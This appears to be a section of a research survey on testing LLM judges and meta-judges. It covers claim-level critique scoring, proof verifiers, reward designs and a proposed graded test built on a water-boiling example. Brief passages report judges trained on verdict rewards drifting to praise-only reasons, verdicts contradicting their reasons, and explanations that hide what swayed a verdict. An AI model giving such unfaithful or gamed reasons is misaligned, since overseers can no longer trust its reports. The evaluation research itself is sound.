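We don't know how many correct judgments the voting models rejected. With only two models voting, a judgment needs both votes to pass, so the filter is strict, and the paper doesn't report how many judgments passed it. The 85.71% precision on coding could mean six correct out of seven, or 24 out of 28. The overall figures weight each subject by its size in the original pool, not by how many judgments passed, so the ratios in the table are approximate. A developer choosing training data can tolerate losing good judgments, but one who wants to find a judge's mistakes needs to know how often the meta-judge rejects correct judgments.

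### Checking a critique claim by claim

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, proposed a way to score the reasons themselves. GPT-4 splits a critique into its smallest separate claims and does the same with a reference critique, which it also writes. Two scores follow:

- Precision is the share of the critique's claims that are true.
- Recall is the share of the reference's claims that the critique covers.

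The overall score, F1, is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

Suppose the answer being evaluated is "Water boils at 90 °C at sea level, and at a higher temperature in the mountains, where the air pressure is lower." A reference critique might make four claims: that the sea-level figure is wrong, that it should be 100 °C, that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, and that the remark about air pressure is right. The critique to be scored is "Wrong. The sea-level figure is wrong, it should be 100 °C, and the answer gives no unit."

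This critique makes three claims. Two are true and the third invents a fault about the unit, so its precision is 2/3. It covers two of the four reference claims and misses the error about mountains, so its recall is 1/2. Its F1 is 0.57.

Padding a critique can inflate its score. If the critique also noted that the answer mentions mountains, its precision would rise to 3/4 and its F1 to 0.60, but it would be no more useful.

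GPT-4 was good at checking single claims. On critiques of 100 answers, its labels matched the human labels for 85% to 89% of claims, about as often as another person's did. It was three to six points less accurate at judging whether a claim was true without a reference answer prepared in advance.

GPT-4's claim-by-claim F1 scores correlated with the human-labelled scores at 0.84 for critiques by people and 0.89 for critiques by models. When GPT-4 gave each critique a single overall mark, the correlations were only 0.51 and 0.39. This comparison is biased towards the claim-by-claim method, because the human-labelled scores use the same formula, list of claims and references. Better evidence comes from a separate experiment, in which the critiques the method preferred led to better revisions of the answers.

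Recall also depends on what the reference includes. Human critiques had a precision of 83% but a recall of only 61%. They contained an average of 3.3 claims, compared with 7.0 in the references, so people may have left out points they thought unimportant. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that recall is a poor measure for creative tasks, since two good critics of a story may make entirely different points.

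### The same verdict for different reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses reasons people gave when comparing two answers, instead of model-written references. GPT-5 turned these reasons into checklists of three to seven specific points. The model under test lists its five most important reasons, and another model scores how well they match the checklist. Each reason can match only one point, so a single broad complaint can't earn credit for several.

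One user asked for adverts for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the same answer as the human experts. The experts had noted that the other answer left out the product's name, broke the limit and used hashtags, and that the better answer dropped a phrase about playing in advance. o3 identified three of these four points. o3-mini identified none, and without checking the length it cited the better answer's emoji and the words "Under 100 Characters" in its heading as strengths.

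Across 1,000 such comparisons, the two models had similar verdict accuracy, but o3-mini's match with the human reasons was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human points. Some of the shortfall may come from the checklists, because a model gets no credit for a real fault that the experts didn't mention. The measure also doesn't directly penalize invented faults, which only use up some of the five places.

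Mathematical proofs allow a stricter check, since an expert can identify exactly where a proof fails. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, collected 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems and had experts locate the errors in each. They scored verifiers first on their verdicts alone, then on whether their reasons also agreed with the experts' analysis.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
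|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

When a rejection counted only if the verifier's reasons were adequate, the share of invalid proofs caught fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points across the eleven verifiers. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections had inadequate reasons, compared with about one in thirteen of Claude's, though Claude rejected far fewer invalid proofs.

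The proofs are harder than average because Kong and colleagues removed those that were trivial to judge. They did this with Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a model they also tested as a verifier, so its last place may partly reflect the filtering.

A score for reasons can mislead if it covers only the correct verdicts. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, by Li and colleagues, found that GPT-4o-mini gave supporting reasons for 75% of its correct verdicts on a hard set, not far below Claude Sonnet 4.5's 86%. But GPT-4o-mini judged only 27% of the pairs correctly, so it got both the verdict and the reasons right on about 20% of them, compared with 77% for Claude. The samples of reasons were small, so the margins of error are wide.

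### Grading with the answer key

Kong and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as a meta-judge to compare each verifier's reasons with the experts' analysis, and it agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. Comparing two explanations is far easier than finding out whether a proof fails, and the same model caught only 38.7% of the invalid proofs when it worked as a verifier without the experts' analysis.

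The same is true of the model that matches reasons to checklists in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. Replacing it with a stronger model hardly changed the scores, which makes it a reliable grader. But a meta-judge in ordinary use has no checklist, and its accuracy with one is weak evidence of how well it would do without one.

### What changes when training rewards the reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* also trained two versions of a judge by reinforcement learning. One version was rewarded only for its verdict, while the other had that reward multiplied by a score for its reasons. (DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier provides a similar score for judgments of proofs.) During training, both versions earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts, but their reasons diverged.

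| | Before training | Verdict rewarded | Verdict and reasons rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with human reasons, general tasks | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Match with human reasons, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Rewarding only verdicts made the judge's reasons worse than before training. The judge increasingly picked a winner and then praised it. The rise to 0.37 is partly to be expected, because training rewarded the same kind of match on the same kind of task. On creative writing, which other annotators had labeled, rewarding reasons did little more than prevent the decline.

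The verdicts also improved. On JudgeBench, which was not used in training, a 14-billion-parameter judge scored 79.1% when trained with both rewards and 70.0% with the verdict reward alone. A 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.0% and 75.7%, respectively. Training with only the reward for reasons failed because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

Kong and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. Their verifier rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs after training that rewarded reasons, compared with 67.3% after training on verdicts alone. That test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is two or three proofs.

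### Errors that judges invent and errors they miss

The most direct way to label a judge's reasons is to have people read them. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) did this for judges that check, step by step, how AI agents handle customer-service requests or data-analysis tasks. Whenever a judge flagged a step as wrong, an annotator marked the criticism as "spot on", as poorly reasoned but in the right place, or as one the judge should not have raised. The table pools the counts from both kinds of task.

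| Judge | Flags | Spot on | Right place, poor reasoning | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

About a third of the flags in the right place had poor reasoning, so a test that checked only location would have passed them. More reasoning effort mainly reduced the unwarranted flags.

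Qwen3 is the best judge by these shares, though only slightly. But it raised far fewer flags than GPT-OSS did at high effort, and found 216 real errors compared with GPT-OSS's 362. These counts are comparable because the judges examined the same work, but they don't show how many errors every judge missed, a limit that Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge. Annotators reviewed only the flagged steps, since looking for unflagged errors would have meant evaluating the agent's work from scratch.

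All three annotators labelled an initial batch of 15 records and agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78). Each remaining record had a single annotator. The annotators could see what happened later in the task, which the judges could not, so some flags they labelled unwarranted may have been reasonable when the judge raised them.

Counsel could be used to test meta-judges, but developers should report results separately for each judge. A meta-judge that approved every flag would be right 60% of the time for Qwen3's flags and 35% of the time for those from low-effort GPT-OSS. A meta-judge could therefore improve its overall score just by recognising which judge raised a flag.

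Experts checked each proof in full in Kong and colleagues' test, so it is possible to count both the invalid proofs a verifier accepted and the valid ones it rejected. GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones, nearly always because it mistook a harmless omission or choice of notation for a real fault. Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones. The two verifiers need opposite corrections, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

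An error that a verifier seems to have invented may be real. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reviewed proofs that the data set labelled as valid but its verifiers had rejected. For GPT-5 mini and stronger models, most of these proofs contained a critical error that the annotators had missed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests verifiers on errors that mathematicians later corrected in their own papers. It treats its precision figures as lower bounds because the mathematicians may not have found every error.

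### A graded test

A better test would combine parts of these studies. The design below does this, but it is not an established standard. Its items are judgments of the earlier answer, "Water boils at 90 °C at sea level, and at a higher temperature in the mountains, where the air pressure is lower."

| Level | Judgment | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | "Wrong. The sea-level figure is 100 °C, and water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains." | Nothing |
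| Off topic | "Wrong. The capital of France is Paris, not Lyon." | It is about another answer |
| Contradictory | "Correct. The sea-level figure should be 100 °C." | The reason contradicts the verdict |
| Wrong verdict | "Correct. The figures are right, and so is the remark about air pressure." | It misses both errors |
| Invented error | "Wrong. The sea-level figure is 100 °C, water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, and the answer gives no unit." | The answer does give a unit |
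| Missed error | "Wrong. The sea-level figure should be 100 °C. The rest is right." | It misses the error about mountains |

The meta-judge would approve or reject each judgment and give a reason. The developer would report the share of judgments it classified correctly at each level. A meta-judge that only compares verdicts would reject the contradictory judgment and the one with the wrong verdict but approve the other three bad ones, so its overall score would depend on how many judgments the test included from each level.

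The order in the table is only a guess at difficulty, so the measured results should decide which levels are hard.

As a control, a second run would show the meta-judge each judgment but hide the question and answer. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) used the same kind of control on sentence pairs like those that Kaushik and colleagues later edited. Model-written examples also need this control because, according to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), they can reveal their labels even when one sentence of the pair is hidden, and different models seem to leave similar traces. A classifier trained on the judgments alone would therefore also be useful, like the surface-only predictors that Chen and colleagues fitted to tests of judges.

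The developer can remove most such clues by using each judgment twice, once with an answer that makes it bad and once with an answer that makes it good. The complaint about the missing unit is sound if the answer says only "90". The judgment that misses the error about mountains is complete if the answer correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature there. Any model that reads only the judgment must then score exactly 50% on these pairs. Contradictory judgments can't be paired this way because they are bad whatever the answer says, so the control should detect them. A high score on contradictory judgments shows only that the meta-judge checks whether the reasons fit the verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures this fit separately from accuracy.

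Results should be counted separately for each kind of fault and for good judgments. Suppose a meta-judge catches 70 of 100 judgments that invent an error and 20 of 100 that miss one, and wrongly rejects 10 of 100 good judgments. Its 45% average on the bad judgments would hide that it checks what a judgment says but rarely looks for what it leaves out. A rejection should count as a catch only if the meta-judge names the planted fault. Otherwise, it could reject a judgment as too short when the planted fault is a missed error, and get credit for a right verdict with a bad reason, which is the weakness this test is meant to expose.

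With 100 judgments at a level, the standard error is up to five points. With 30, it is up to nine, which is too large to tell a moderately good meta-judge from one that guesses.

Planted faults may not resemble the ones judges make on their own, so the test also needs a level of natural judgments, labeled by people who have read the whole answer. When a judgment reports an error that isn't on the reference list, those people should check the answer before counting the error as invented.

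Even when a judge's reasons are sound, they may not be the ones that produced its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labels answers as the work of, say, an expert or a human, and checks whether a label that changes the verdict is also mentioned in the judge's explanation. A meta-judge that is given only the explanation can't detect the influence of a label the explanation leaves out. To detect it, the developer would have to run the judge again with the label changed.
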